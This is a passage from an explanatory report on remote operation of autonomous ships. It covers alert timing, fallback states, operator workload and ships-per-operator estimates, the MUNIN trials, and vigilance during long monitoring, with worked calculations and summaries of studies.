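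A master who walks onto the bridge has lived aboard the ship and already knows its load, its quirks and roughly where it is. The survey by Wróbel and colleagues covers conventional ships with such masters. A remote operator doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but one who has never seen the ship may still need longer than those masters did.

The masters' answers suggest that they need about as much time when less is available. For their most recent emergency call, they reported needing 3.2 minutes on average and having 10.3. For the most stressful one, they needed almost the same time but had only 8.1 minutes. Wróbel and colleagues suppose that masters always come as fast as they can and find out how urgent the matter is when they arrive. If remote operators behave similarly, designers cannot count on them to respond faster when time is short and have to make the alert come earlier.

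A time budget makes this concrete. Suppose that two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, and that the automation on one of them alerts its operator when they are 4 nautical miles apart. They will meet in eight minutes. The times in the table are assumptions for illustration:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The alert arrives and the operator notices it | 15 seconds |
| The operator passes another ship to a colleague | 30 seconds |
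| The operator works out what is happening | 2 minutes |
| The operator chooses a manoeuvre and takes control | 30 seconds |
| The command reaches the ship | 1 second |
| The ship turns and moves far enough off its track | 3 minutes |
| **Total** | **6 minutes 16 seconds** |

The operator has 1 minute 44 seconds to spare. If the alert comes at 3 miles instead of 4, the operator has only six minutes and finishes the manoeuvre 16 seconds too late. The same happens at 4 miles if the operator needs four minutes to understand the situation, and nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency. The link delay hardly matters here, because increasing it from one second to five would use up only four seconds of the margin.

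The time budget is very different for a small ferry like the one in the NTNU experiment, where 60 seconds was enough and 20 seconds was often too short. The ferry responds almost at once, so the operator uses nearly all of the time to notice and understand the situation.

### What a fallback state buys

If the operator may not be ready in time, the ship needs something safe to do in the meantime. The Code calls this a *fallback state*, which is defined in advance and which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope (the limits it is designed to operate within). For example, the ship might slow down, hold position or anchor. It should notify the operator when it enters the state, and should be able to drop its anchor automatically or on a remote command.

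A smaller fault does not have to trigger a fallback. If one camera fails but the ship can still operate safely with the others, the Code treats this as a *degraded state*. But a ship that cannot remain in any of its fallback states needs a contingency plan.

A fallback state gives the operator time, provided it stays safe for as long as the operator needs it. In the head-on meeting, reducing one ship's speed from 15 to 5 knots would lower the closing speed from 30 to 20 knots. From 4 miles, the operator would have 12 minutes instead of 8, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. But a slower ship responds more slowly to its rudder, and the other ship's officers may have planned their manoeuvre around its earlier speed.

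Stopping is not always safe either, as the NTNU ferry's encounter with two boats shows. A stopped cargo ship drifting at one knot moves about 300 metres in ten minutes, which is harmless in mid-ocean but could be disastrous near rocks. Anchoring needs suitable depth and a clear seabed. For reasons like these, IMO allows for several fallback states on one ship and says that more than one may have to be available at any time, depending on the risk assessment.

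*Foundation models on the bridge* provides some evidence on how to choose between them. The researchers took 40 pictures of harbour scenes containing a hazard, such as a fire, a person in the water or a divers' flag, and drew possible short paths on each. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. Holding position was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and taking the path farthest to starboard was acceptable in 50%. An AI model that interprets images chose an acceptable option in 68%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the model may not be better than the simple rules. The result for holding position is more useful to a designer, because people often judged this obvious default to be wrong.

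The researchers also calculated how the model's choices would change the vessel's distance from the fire in ten scenes, at a speed of one knot. After a minute, the vessel would be 3.5 metres farther away on average, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther. Continuing on course would bring it 4.3 metres closer. The distances are small, and the calculation assumes that the fire does not move.

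In the five runs on the water, a person triggered the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the operator then took control with a joystick. On a busy canal, some operators would have less time than that to respond. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well, although many models missed the small divers' flag. The researchers tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones are likely to be better. The whole sequence worked on a real vessel, but the runs do not show whether the fallback improved the operator's decisions.

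A lost connection is the hardest test of a fallback state, because the ship's machinery has to maintain that state with no operator able to correct it. When the link returns, the operator has to rebuild situation awareness from the beginning, and the traffic may have changed completely.

### What improves ashore

Working ashore has advantages too. Operators don't get seasick or have to steady themselves to read a chart, and they are safe from a fire or flooding on the ship. An engineer or a second navigator may be sitting a few metres away. At one ROC that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet when a colleague is busy with a critical event. A ship's officer alone on the bridge at night can call the master, but few ships carry a specialist in battery systems, whereas an ROC could employ one for a whole fleet.

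Some of these benefits have drawbacks. Participants thought the backup arrangement could fail with a larger fleet, because two ships may need help at once. Operators also sit still and look at screens for long periods; one ROC had up to 13 screens at a single workstation.

Almost everything in this comparison of bridge and ROC is inferred. Saghafian and colleagues read 26 papers in full and found only eight that reported empirical maritime research on human factors or human-centred design. Going by their summaries, none of the eight had the same people do the same task both on a bridge and in an ROC. *Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations* (2021), a review by Kari and Steinert, draws on remote work with aircraft, cranes, trains, cars and mines as well as ships. That is sensible for finding possible problems, but a crane driver's experience cannot show how much a navigator loses. The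 Dutch research institute MARIN identified 11 key risk areas in the remote navigation of inland vessels, but it did so through task analysis and risk assessment.

The measured results are narrower, since the NTNU experiment compared conditions only within an ROC. In the survey, masters rated officers' handovers above bridge alarms, which supports the concern about losing the crew's explanations. However, the masters answered from memory and never had to work without those explanations.

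Researchers could measure much of the rest with existing equipment. The same navigators could steer the same simulated ship with motion and sound switched on and off, and then with different delays in the picture. To test the engineers' claim about sounds and smells, a ferry company could have its crews record every fault they notice before the alarm and every suspicion that turns out to be wrong. After a year, the company would know how many early warnings it would have missed with nobody in the engine room.

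## Workload and the number of ships per operator

An operator ashore can make mistakes from having too much or too little to do. Workload is the demand of a task relative to a person's available mental capacity, so the same three ships may be light work for a rested operator and heavy work for someone still learning the displays. The number of ships per operator is probably the part of the workload that a company can change most easily, and the company has a strong reason to raise that number. One company that runs an ROC told Man and Persson that its business model depended largely on saving crew costs, which it put at 50% to 60% of operating costs on short routes.

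### Too much demand and too little

Under heavy demand, people concentrate on one part of the task and neglect the rest, which psychologists call *cognitive tunnelling*. This is often sensible, because dropping less urgent work frees capacity for the emergency. It is a problem when something in the neglected part becomes more urgent. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial for the MUNIN project in which one operator who was handling several tasks at once developed tunnel vision and missed an alarm.

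When workload is light, attention lapses and people become bored or drowsy. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis written at the Dutch institute MARIN, cites a theory that mental capacity shrinks when a task is undemanding. If so, the operator has less capacity available when an alarm sounds. Underload is also harder to notice than overload, because the operator looks calm instead of visibly falling behind.

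A remote operator may experience both boredom and information overload within an hour. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) expected boredom to be the greater risk once the automation matures, with information overload following when something goes wrong. Giving an operator more ships to relieve boredom also increases the load in an emergency.

Textbooks often draw performance against workload as an upside-down U, with the best performance at moderate workload. The curve is a fair summary, but it doesn't explain a particular error well, because almost any error can be attributed to either too little or too much workload. To use the curve, researchers need to measure workload separately from performance.

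### Ratings, second tasks and body signals

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, divided by 15.

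Suppose an operator gives these ratings out of 100, where a high performance score means failure:

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

The weighted workload score is 66, but the simple average is 51, mainly because sitting at a desk takes no physical effort. Studies that skip the weighting can therefore understate how demanding control-room work feels. A single rating at the end also combines 50 quiet minutes and 10 frantic ones into one number.

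A *secondary task* measures an operator's spare capacity during the work. For example, the operator might switch off a buzzer as fast as possible while supervising ships. Slower responses suggest that the ships are taking up more attention. However, responding to the buzzer adds to the workload.

Body signals need no answer from the operator. Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025), in *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing*, environments, describe four:

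| Method | What it records | Expected change under load or stress |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiography (ECG) | Heartbeat | Faster beat, less variation between beats |
| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity | Higher conductance |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | More power at 4–8 Hz, less at 8–12.5 Hz |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain | More oxygenated blood, up to a limit |

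Engineers hope to build control rooms that read such signals continuously and simplify the displays, or call a colleague, when an operator is struggling.

### Four sensors and a game of Tetris

Dybvik and colleagues tested all four signals together on 30 people aged 19 to 42, nearly all of them students. They wanted a fast-changing task that needed no nautical training, so they used Tetris, the falling-block computer game. Each participant played three four-minute games. One was slow, one was fast, and one sped up from the slow level to a level beyond the fast one. The game restarted if the blocks reached the top of the screen. An alarm sounded five times in each game, and participants had to switch it off quickly. The best performer won a gift certificate worth 1,000 Norwegian kroner.

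The scores and ratings separated the slow game clearly from the other two:

| Average | Slow | Speeding up | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games started in four minutes (fewer is better) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Rated workload (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Rated stress (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The sensors did less well. Neither skin conductance nor the time participants took to switch off the alarm differed between the games. ECG did not distinguish the slow game from the fast one, although two of its many measures suggested more stress in the second half of the accelerating game. EEG showed differences between the slow and fast games at a few electrodes, but none within the accelerating game.

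fNIRS was the most sensitive and the most puzzling. As the game sped up, brain activation fell. Dybvik and colleagues suggest that participants grew mentally tired or gave up once the game was beyond them. That matters for a control room that adjusts itself to the operator. Software that reads low activation as spare capacity could assign another ship to someone who has just stopped coping.

Dybvik and colleagues describe most of the study's limits themselves. The prize and the alarms probably kept participants tense in all three games, and the researchers would leave both out of a similar experiment. The TLX ratings for mental demand, arguably the most important scale here, were lost because of an error. Even slow Tetris keeps a player's hands and eyes busy, so the experiment did not test the kind of underload that comes from watching an empty sea.

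Kari, Gausdal and Steinert (2022), in *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, came closer to the real task by having participants supervise simulated ships from a separate room. Using EEG and the TLX, they found that stress changed significantly when operators had more ships and when the weather was harsh, but not when there was a risk of an accident. They ran nine experiments with only three men, too few to rule out an effect of accident risk, and it would be surprising if there were none.

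For now, a company would learn more about whether its operators are overloaded by asking them and checking their work than by attaching sensors to them.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers usually estimate fan-out, the number of robots or ships one person can supervise, from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot or ship can go without attention before it stops performing acceptably. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

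Suppose a ship can sail for 20 minutes on its own and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The operator deals with the first ship from minute 0 to minute 4 and doesn't have to return to it until minute 24. Those 20 minutes are enough for five other ships at 4 minutes each. Counting the first ship, the operator can supervise

ships = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 20/4 + 1 = 6.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate the same limit from *attention demand*, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. Here it is 4/(4 + 20), or one sixth, so six ships take up all of the operator's time. Six is therefore the maximum, and a manager who assigns that many leaves the operator no time to take a break, brief a colleague or think about anything unusual.

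The estimate also depends heavily on neglect time and interaction time, which nobody has measured for cargo ships. According to Arholm, the MUNIN project planned for an operator to watch six ships actively for 5 minutes each, then all of them passively for 30 minutes. In the formula, each ship would have 55 minutes of neglect and 5 of interaction, which gives a maximum of 12 ships. Six ships would take up half the operator's time, as long as none needed more than its 5 minutes.

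Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage. They argue that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long the human *believes* it can. If an operator trusts a ship for only 10 of its 20 safe minutes, the estimate falls to 10/4 + 1, or 3.5 ships. An operator who trusts it for 40 minutes will appear to manage more ships, but each ship may need help for half that time.

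### When two ships need attention at once

Under the formula, ships need the operator's attention one at a time, but in practice several can need it at once. Suppose each ship needs attention one sixth of the time, independently of the others. With six ships, the chance that none needs attention at a given moment is (5/6)⁶, or 33%, and the chance that exactly one does is 6 × 1/6 × (5/6)⁵, or 40%. Two or more therefore need attention at once about 26% of the time, compared with 7% for three ships.

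Those figures assume that somebody helps each ship immediately. With one operator, the second ship has to wait, and a third may join it. Engineers have a standard queueing model for this, originally for a repairer who looks after a fixed number of machines. If the 20 and 4 minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random, the operator of six ships is idle for a share of

1/(1 + 6r + 30r² + 120r³ + 360r⁴ + 720r⁵ + 720r⁶), where r = 4/20.

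That is 19%, so the operator is busy 81% of the time and completes an interaction about every 5 minutes. Each ship's turn therefore comes round every 29.7 minutes instead of every 24, and the difference of 5.7 minutes is the average wait. The same calculation for smaller numbers gives:

| Ships | Two or more need attention, if help is immediate | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 47% | 1.5 minutes |
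| 4 | 13% | 60% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 20% | 72% | 4.0 minutes |
| 6 | 26% | 81% | 5.7 minutes |

Doubling the number of ships from three to six nearly quadruples the time a ship waits for the operator. Because some ships are still waiting when others begin to need attention, two or more of the six need attention 58% of the time, compared with 26% if the operator could attend to each one immediately.

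A routine check can usually wait six minutes, and an operator can break off a check when an alarm sounds. The main danger is two urgent events at once. Suppose each of six ships has an urgent event every 100 hours, and it lasts half an hour. When one ship's event begins, the chance that one of the other five already has one is about 5 × 0.5/100, or 2.5%. The six ships together have six events every 100 hours, so two would overlap roughly every 670 hours, or about every four weeks at a desk staffed around the clock.

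### When ships get into trouble together

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, predict the performance of robot teams "under certain independence assumptions". Those assumptions often fail for ships, because ferries on the same fjord meet the same fog, and even ships on different oceans may share a satellite service or a faulty software update.

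Shared weather makes it more likely that several ships will need attention at once. Suppose each ship needs attention 10% of the time in calm weather and 50% in rough weather, and that all six ships are in rough weather together one sixth of the time. The average is still one sixth. The share of time in which two or more ships need attention falls slightly, from 26% to 24%, but the share in which four or more need it rises from 0.9% to 5.8%. A manager who looked only at the average workload, or only at how often two or more ships needed attention at once, would miss this increase.

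A failed link shared by all six ships is the extreme case, because they all need attention at once. If the ships were independent, this would happen for about 11 minutes a year, so a one-hour link failure equals more than five years of such time.

Road traffic has the same problem on a larger scale. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support every vehicle in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help per 397 hours of driving. That rate comes from one company's test cars in California in 2018. In a region-wide emergency, a large part of the fleet could need help within minutes, and a staff sized for average demand could not respond to all the requests.

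### The MUNIN trials

The often repeated figure of six ships per operator comes from the MUNIN project, which ran from 2012 to 2015, and it began as an assumption. In March 2014, before the trials, the slides *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) listed one operator for every six vessels, with a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and a relief operator for every 30. Two months later, Porathe (2014) wrote in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* that the number was still to be determined and would depend largely on the interface.

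*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a workstation with six screens for supervising bulk carriers that would cross the ocean without a crew and take people aboard near port. Each ship had a dashboard that sorted 145 items of information into nine groups, and each group had a green, yellow or red flag. A yellow flag meant that the operator should check something, and a red flag meant that the operator had to act at once.

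The project held three test sessions. The first two, at Warnemünde in Germany, were meant to test whether an operator could handle a single event on one ship, such as an engine fault or another vessel that failed to give way. The screens showed six ships, but only one at a time was supposed to have a problem.

Even so, the trials exposed a bottleneck that the fan-out formula leaves out. Man and colleagues observed four master mariners and an engineer who took turns in the roles. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and later admitted, "I called the captain late". The captain then had to make the final decision without having followed the events. There was no rule for when the operator had to ask for help. Interaction time therefore includes the time to brief a captain, while the other five ships are still sailing.

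The project added the third session, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in May 2015, to test how participants handled two events at once. The six scenarios put yellow flags, red flags or both on one or two ships, while participants also dealt with distractions such as radio calls. MacKinnon and colleagues report that participants generally performed well and found reasonable ways to decide what to do first. Parallel events demanded more attention, however, and the researchers warned that more complex events might still overload an operator.

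Their formal verdict on six ships with two simultaneous events was "inconclusive due to limited data analysis", with the hypothesis provisionally "not declined". This is a weak result, because a study can fail to reject a hypothesis simply by having too little data. The report also gives no threshold for an "adequate" workload and no comparison with three or four ships. Arholm makes a similar criticism. Yet Kari and colleagues, citing the same report, wrote that the results indicated the hypothesis about the interface should be accepted, so an assumption from 2014 was starting to be treated as a finding.

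The planned relief operator could help with only one emergency at a time. If the relief operator takes over a colleague's other five ships whenever one ship has an urgent event, and events are as frequent as in the example above, then in a group of 30 ships about one event in seven would begin while the relief operator was already busy. *Introducing ROADS (2025)*, a study of remote control for automated vehicles at road works, asks more generally how many extra operators the other N − 1 vehicles need when one of N needs a takeover.

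### Switching and the carryover effect

Switching from one ship to another takes time, even when no ship is waiting. The operator has to work out where the second ship is, what it was doing and what has changed. If this adds a minute to each turn, the earlier estimate falls from six ships to five (20/5 + 1). If it adds two minutes, the estimate falls to just over four.

The operator can also attribute something that is true of one ship to another, which is called the *carryover effect*. For example, an operator who has just checked a ferry with its battery at 80% turns to its sister ship, whose battery is at 30%, and sends it on a detour that it cannot complete. The first ferry could have completed the detour, and the second ferry's screen shows no fault.

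Experienced mariners and other experts consistently described mixing up ships to Man and Persson as a latent risk. It is also latent in Reason's sense, because a company creates the conditions for it by buying identical ships, giving them identical screens and assigning them all to one person. Standard screens make each ship's information quicker to read, so a designer has to weigh faster switching against more mix-ups. Large names and a distinct colour for each ship might help with both.

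The evidence for carryover consists of interviews and reasoning, so how often it happens is unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by freezing a simulation just after the operator switches ships, asking for the current ship's course, battery level and next waypoint, and counting the wrong answers that would have been right for the previous ship.

Software can reduce how often operators are forced to switch between ships. Porathe proposed a planning display that warns when two of an operator's ships will need attention at the same time, such as when a pilot is leaving one ship while another pilot is boarding the other. The display would work for scheduled tasks but not for emergencies.

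### What vessel traffic staffing adds

Vessel traffic services (VTS) are shore centres that monitor ships in a port or strait and advise them by radio. Their operators already follow many ships at once, so their staffing seems like a useful guide to how many autonomous ships one operator can supervise.

Yoo and Kim (2021), in *Optimal Staffing for Vessel Traffic Service Operators*, studied the vessel traffic service centre at Yeosu, a busy South Korean port. They added up the time operators need for monitoring traffic and giving information, for helping ships that arrive, leave or anchor, and for preventing close encounters. If the total for one hour of traffic is two hours of work, the centre needs two workstations. They counted ships and encounters from 13 days of tracking data, took most task times from a survey of 20 operators, and timed recorded radio calls. A ship entering the area,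 for instance, takes 80.5 seconds of an operator's time, not counting monitoring.

Between midnight and 1 a.m. on 2 June 2014, there were 78 vessels in the area. Monitoring took 1.2 hours of work, assistance 0.3 and encounters 0.2, so the centre needed 1.7 workstations and had three. For each hour of the day, Yoo and Kim then used the requirement from the busiest of the 13 days, raising any figure below the existing three workstations to three. The requirement was 7.0 between 7 and 8 a.m., but the average across the day was 4.0, so they recommended adding a fourth workstation.

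With a fourth workstation, nine of the 24 hours would still be short of workstations on their busiest days. If accidents are most likely in the peaks, the average is the wrong number to plan with, though Yoo and Kim point out that fixed breaks and changeovers make it hard to move staff around by the hour. The peak requirement of seven workstations may be too high, because it means that each operator at the three existing workstations had 2.3 hours of work to do in one hour. Either the operators skipped much of that work, or they can watch several ships at a glance and the method counts the same minutes more than once. The task times also came from operators who nearly all wanted more workstations, which could have influenced their answers.

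The figure of 78 vessels per 1.7 workstations doesn't apply to an ROC, because nearly all those ships had a crew who kept watch and steered, so their safety didn't depend only on the VTS operator noticing them. The method is more useful than the number, since an ROC company could list its own tasks, time them in a simulator and replay a month of real traffic to find the hours with the highest workload.

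The number of ships per workstation also strongly affects how many operators a company must employ. Yoo and Kim calculate that one workstation staffed day and night needs about six employees, allowing for leave, training and breaks. The company therefore employs about one operator per ship if each workstation supervises six ships, and about two per ship if it supervises three.

### Beyond three ships

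The NTNU experiment, in which operators did worse with three ferries than with one, tested no more than three. Arholm tested up to six ships in an early version of MARIN's control centre. Thirteen men aged 21 to 72, all with some experience of navigation, each supervised one, three or six ships in four simulated scenarios, three of which included a planned incident. Those with three or six ships reported lower situation awareness and higher workload than those with one. With only four or five people in each group, the ages and skills of a few individuals could have affected the comparison. Arholm concluded that this particular interface did not support awareness of more than one ship, which leaves open the possibility that a better one would.

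That leaves no solid evidence for any number above three. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports that there is no known published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. In a Japanese simulator study of remote operators who monitor several ships, *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究*, 前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues (2026) describe decision-making in such work as insufficiently understood.

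Some companies are planning more cautiously than MUNIN did. One ferry operator told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six vessels, or two to three ships per navigator. The safety of this arrangement depends on the route as much as the number of ships, since three ferries that all berth at 8 a.m. could be harder to supervise than six ships in mid-ocean. Before removing the crews, a company can have operators ashore shadow the fleet for a few months and log every time two ships would have needed them at once. It can then replace the assumed one sixth with a measured figure.

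## Vigilance and boredom during long monitoring

When no ship needs help, the operator's job is to watch, possibly for hours. Officers on crewed bridges already do much of this work. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) wrote in its annual report for 2024 that "humans do not make good monitors" and that under-stimulated people find other things to do, according to the BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash*. MAIB was responding to several collisions, including one in 2025 between the cargo ship Solong and the tanker Stena Immaculate. An interim MAIB report suggested that neither ship had a dedicated lookout.

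MAIB also found that watchkeepers are often reluctant to use alert functions that would warn them of a problem, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025). These judgements are drawn from accidents, so they can't show how many quiet watches go well. They do suggest that a fair standard for an ROC is the watch real officers keep, including their lapses.

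### Vigilant, bored or sleepy

In 1957, the psychologist Norman Mackworth defined vigilance as "a state of readiness to detect and respond to certain small changes" that come at random times. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues use this definition in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of response, as a monitoring task goes on.

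Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of having nothing engaging to do, and sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep. Both differ from poor vigilance. A passenger waiting for a delayed train may be bored and still check the departure board every minute. An operator absorbed in one ship's engine trouble is neither bored nor sleepy, but may be slow to notice anything on the other ships.

Poor vigilance, boredom and low arousal often occur together. Ricciardi, in *Boredom makes me nervous*, cites a study of remote aircraft control that linked long vigilance tasks to boredom and falling arousal. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which air traffic controllers who reported more boredom reacted more slowly. That correlation doesn't establish that boredom slowed them down, so a company that wants to assess its operators' vigilance has to measure detection as well as ask how bored they are.

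### Two ways to miss a boat

Suppose an operator has to tell the radar echoes of small boats from those of waves. Signal detection theory separates how well the operator can tell them apart (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence the operator requires before reporting a boat (the *criterion*). Researchers estimate both from the percentage of boats that the operator reports (the hit rate) and the percentage of waves that the operator reports as boats (the false alarm rate).

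In this invented example, detection falls by the same amount for two different reasons:

| Part of the watch | Boats reported | Waves reported | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

To calculate these values, a researcher converts each percentage into z, its distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations. Here 84% becomes 1, 69% becomes 0.5, 31% becomes −0.5, 16% becomes −1 and 7% becomes −1.5. Then

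d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

With the stricter criterion, d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, the same as at the start. The operator can still tell boats from waves but reports only the clearest echoes. With lower sensitivity, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and the operator has become worse at telling them apart. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so a manager who counted only missed boats could not distinguish them.

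A clearer display or a rest might restore sensitivity, but an operator with a strict criterion may instead need an easy way to report a doubtful echo without taking control of the ship. Becoming stricter can be sensible when boats are rare. If only one echo in 1,000 is a boat, an operator who reports 16% of the waves makes about 160 false reports for that one boat.

Real ROC watches rarely provide enough events for this analysis. If two boats appear in a month, the hit rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, so researchers need simulated events to find out which kind of decline occurred.

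### Why detection gets worse

According to the *resource* explanation, continuous watching is hard work and uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers. According to the *underload* explanation, the task is too undemanding to keep the person alert. A third explanation is *mind-wandering*, in which attention drifts to the person's own thoughts while their eyes may stay on the screen. The three lead to different predictions for a remote operator:

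| Explanation | Detection should fall fastest when | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted resources | Echoes are faint or there are many ships to watch | A rest |
| Underload | The sea is empty and the operator has nothing to do | A moderate extra task |
| Mind-wandering | The operator's thoughts are more absorbing than the screen | A regular reason to look back |

Mind-wandering should also produce intermittent errors rather than a steady slowing. The operator would respond normally to one event and miss the next completely, which an average reaction time could easily hide.

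Researchers also disagree about how much the design of the work affects the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes Hancock's view that typical laboratory displays cause the decrement by boring people and depriving them of control. If so, a well-designed ROC might largely avoid it. Warm and colleagues argue that automation increases the risk however good the display is, because it turns active control into monitoring.

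*Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) cites 1948 experiments by Mackworth in which attention fell most during the first hour of monitoring. If supervising ships has the same effect, relieving an operator after four hours would be too late to prevent most of the decline. But in the NTNU ferry experiment, monitoring for 30 minutes rather than 5 had little effect on performance, so this decline may not appear in every supervisory task.

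### Four hours with four vehicles

In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, the length of a traditional watch at sea. They had to give input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), supervised by Cummings, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

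Hart tested 39 people aged 19 to 32, but software failures left usable data from only 30. Each participant supervised four vehicles that searched a map for targets. The automation planned the routes and regularly prompted the participant to review its plan. Participants also had to identify targets and approve attacks on hostile ones. Only four targets were used, and one became available each hour. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map.

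Three participants at a time sat in the same room, working on separate missions. They could talk, eat, read, use their phones or browse the internet on a spare screen. Each received $125 and had a chance of winning a $250 gift card for the best performance.

The compulsory tasks took about four and a half minutes of the four hours (1.9%), but participants kept busy for about 27 minutes (11.4%) by ordering extra searches and changing plans. The total did not differ significantly between the groups with 10-, 20- and 30-minute intervals, and people who had less to do made more work for themselves.

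Hart classified participants' attention from video recordings. They looked only at the task for 34% of the time, combined it with something else, such as eating, for 22%, and were distracted for the remaining 44%. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. These figures measure where people looked, and people can look at something without noticing it, as with the gorilla in the ferry simulator.

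The best performer, a 19-year-old student, gave the task her undivided attention for 75% of the time and was distracted for 12%. The second-best performer was distracted for 37% of the time according to Hart's table, almost a third according to Mastracchio and colleagues, and about 45% according to Mkrtchyan and colleagues, from the same laboratory. All three agree that he did nearly as well as she did despite being much more distracted.

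He managed this by looking back at his mission often, about once every 86 seconds during a political debate that lasted about two hours. His debating partner turned to a project on her own laptop whenever he looked at his screen, and she was not among the top performers.

### Did distraction help?

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group without phones or company. Hart's eight top performers were distracted 41% of the time on average, only slightly less than the 44% for all participants.

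Participants who gave the task their undivided attention for more of the time tended to perform better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Those who did worst at destroying hostile targets were distracted 56% of the time, compared with 41% for those who did best. These results suggest that people can do well while often looking away if they look back often enough. It is unknown whether looking away helped them stay alert.

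Mastracchio and colleagues write in their abstract that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did the ability to maintain directed attention. Taken literally, this means participants responded faster as they became less attentive, perhaps because of practice. Readers who expect a vigilance decrement could instead take "decreased" to mean that responses got worse. Hart's thesis doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it tests for a decline over time using directed attention rather than reaction times. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people looked away more as the hours passed, but it should not be cited as showing that they reacted more slowly.

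Hart found that participants with more compulsory work responded more slowly to some prompts, even though none of them was busy. Hart explains this with the theory that mental capacity shrinks when there is too little to do. The correlation only weakly supports this theory, because people who work slowly take longer over each compulsory task, which by itself makes them count as busier.

### From drones to ships

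In the experiment, as in an ROC, the vehicles moved slowly, the automation did most of the work, and one person supervised several vehicles in a room with other people.

The MIT experiment had far more events, however. Even participants with the longest interval got about eight requests to review a plan, in addition to the four targets. In the earlier example of six ships that each have an urgent event every 100 hours, an operator would wait almost 17 hours on average for one. That operator might have to stay ready for a whole shift in which nothing urgent happens, which no participant in the MIT experiment had to do.

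Looking away also has different consequences: a participant who found a target late lost points, whereas a late response to a ship can end in a collision. If the second-best performer's glances were short and evenly spaced, he would next look at the screen an average of 43 seconds after an event began, and at most 86 seconds after. The operator in the head-on meeting described earlier, who had 1 minute 44 seconds to spare, could just tolerate that delay. With only 20 seconds to act, as in the hardest ferry conditions, an operator who glanced at the same intervals would look at the screen within that time in fewer than a quarter of cases.

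Participants were also mostly young, and none of them did the work for a living. Professional operators could lose their licences and have more reason to keep watching, but they also have to do the job again the next night. In a later experiment with the same simulation, Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that nine students were distracted for only 12% of the time, so a company should not use the 44% figure to predict its operators' behaviour.

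The evidence on personality, boredom proneness and gaming experience is too weak to base hiring decisions on. According to MIT News, conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but in the later experiment it was only marginally correlated with performance, and only in one of the two conditions. The best and worst performers scored the same on a boredom-proneness questionnaire. Hart found that regular video gamers did worse at destroying hostile targets, while in the NTNU experiment there was no overall difference between gamers and navigators.

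### Prompts and added tasks

Mkrtchyan and colleagues got the idea of prompting people to look back from the second-best performer's habit. Their nine students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with prompts and one without. The prompts were doorbell-like chimes played through wireless headphones, and they came more often and then less often in a cycle.

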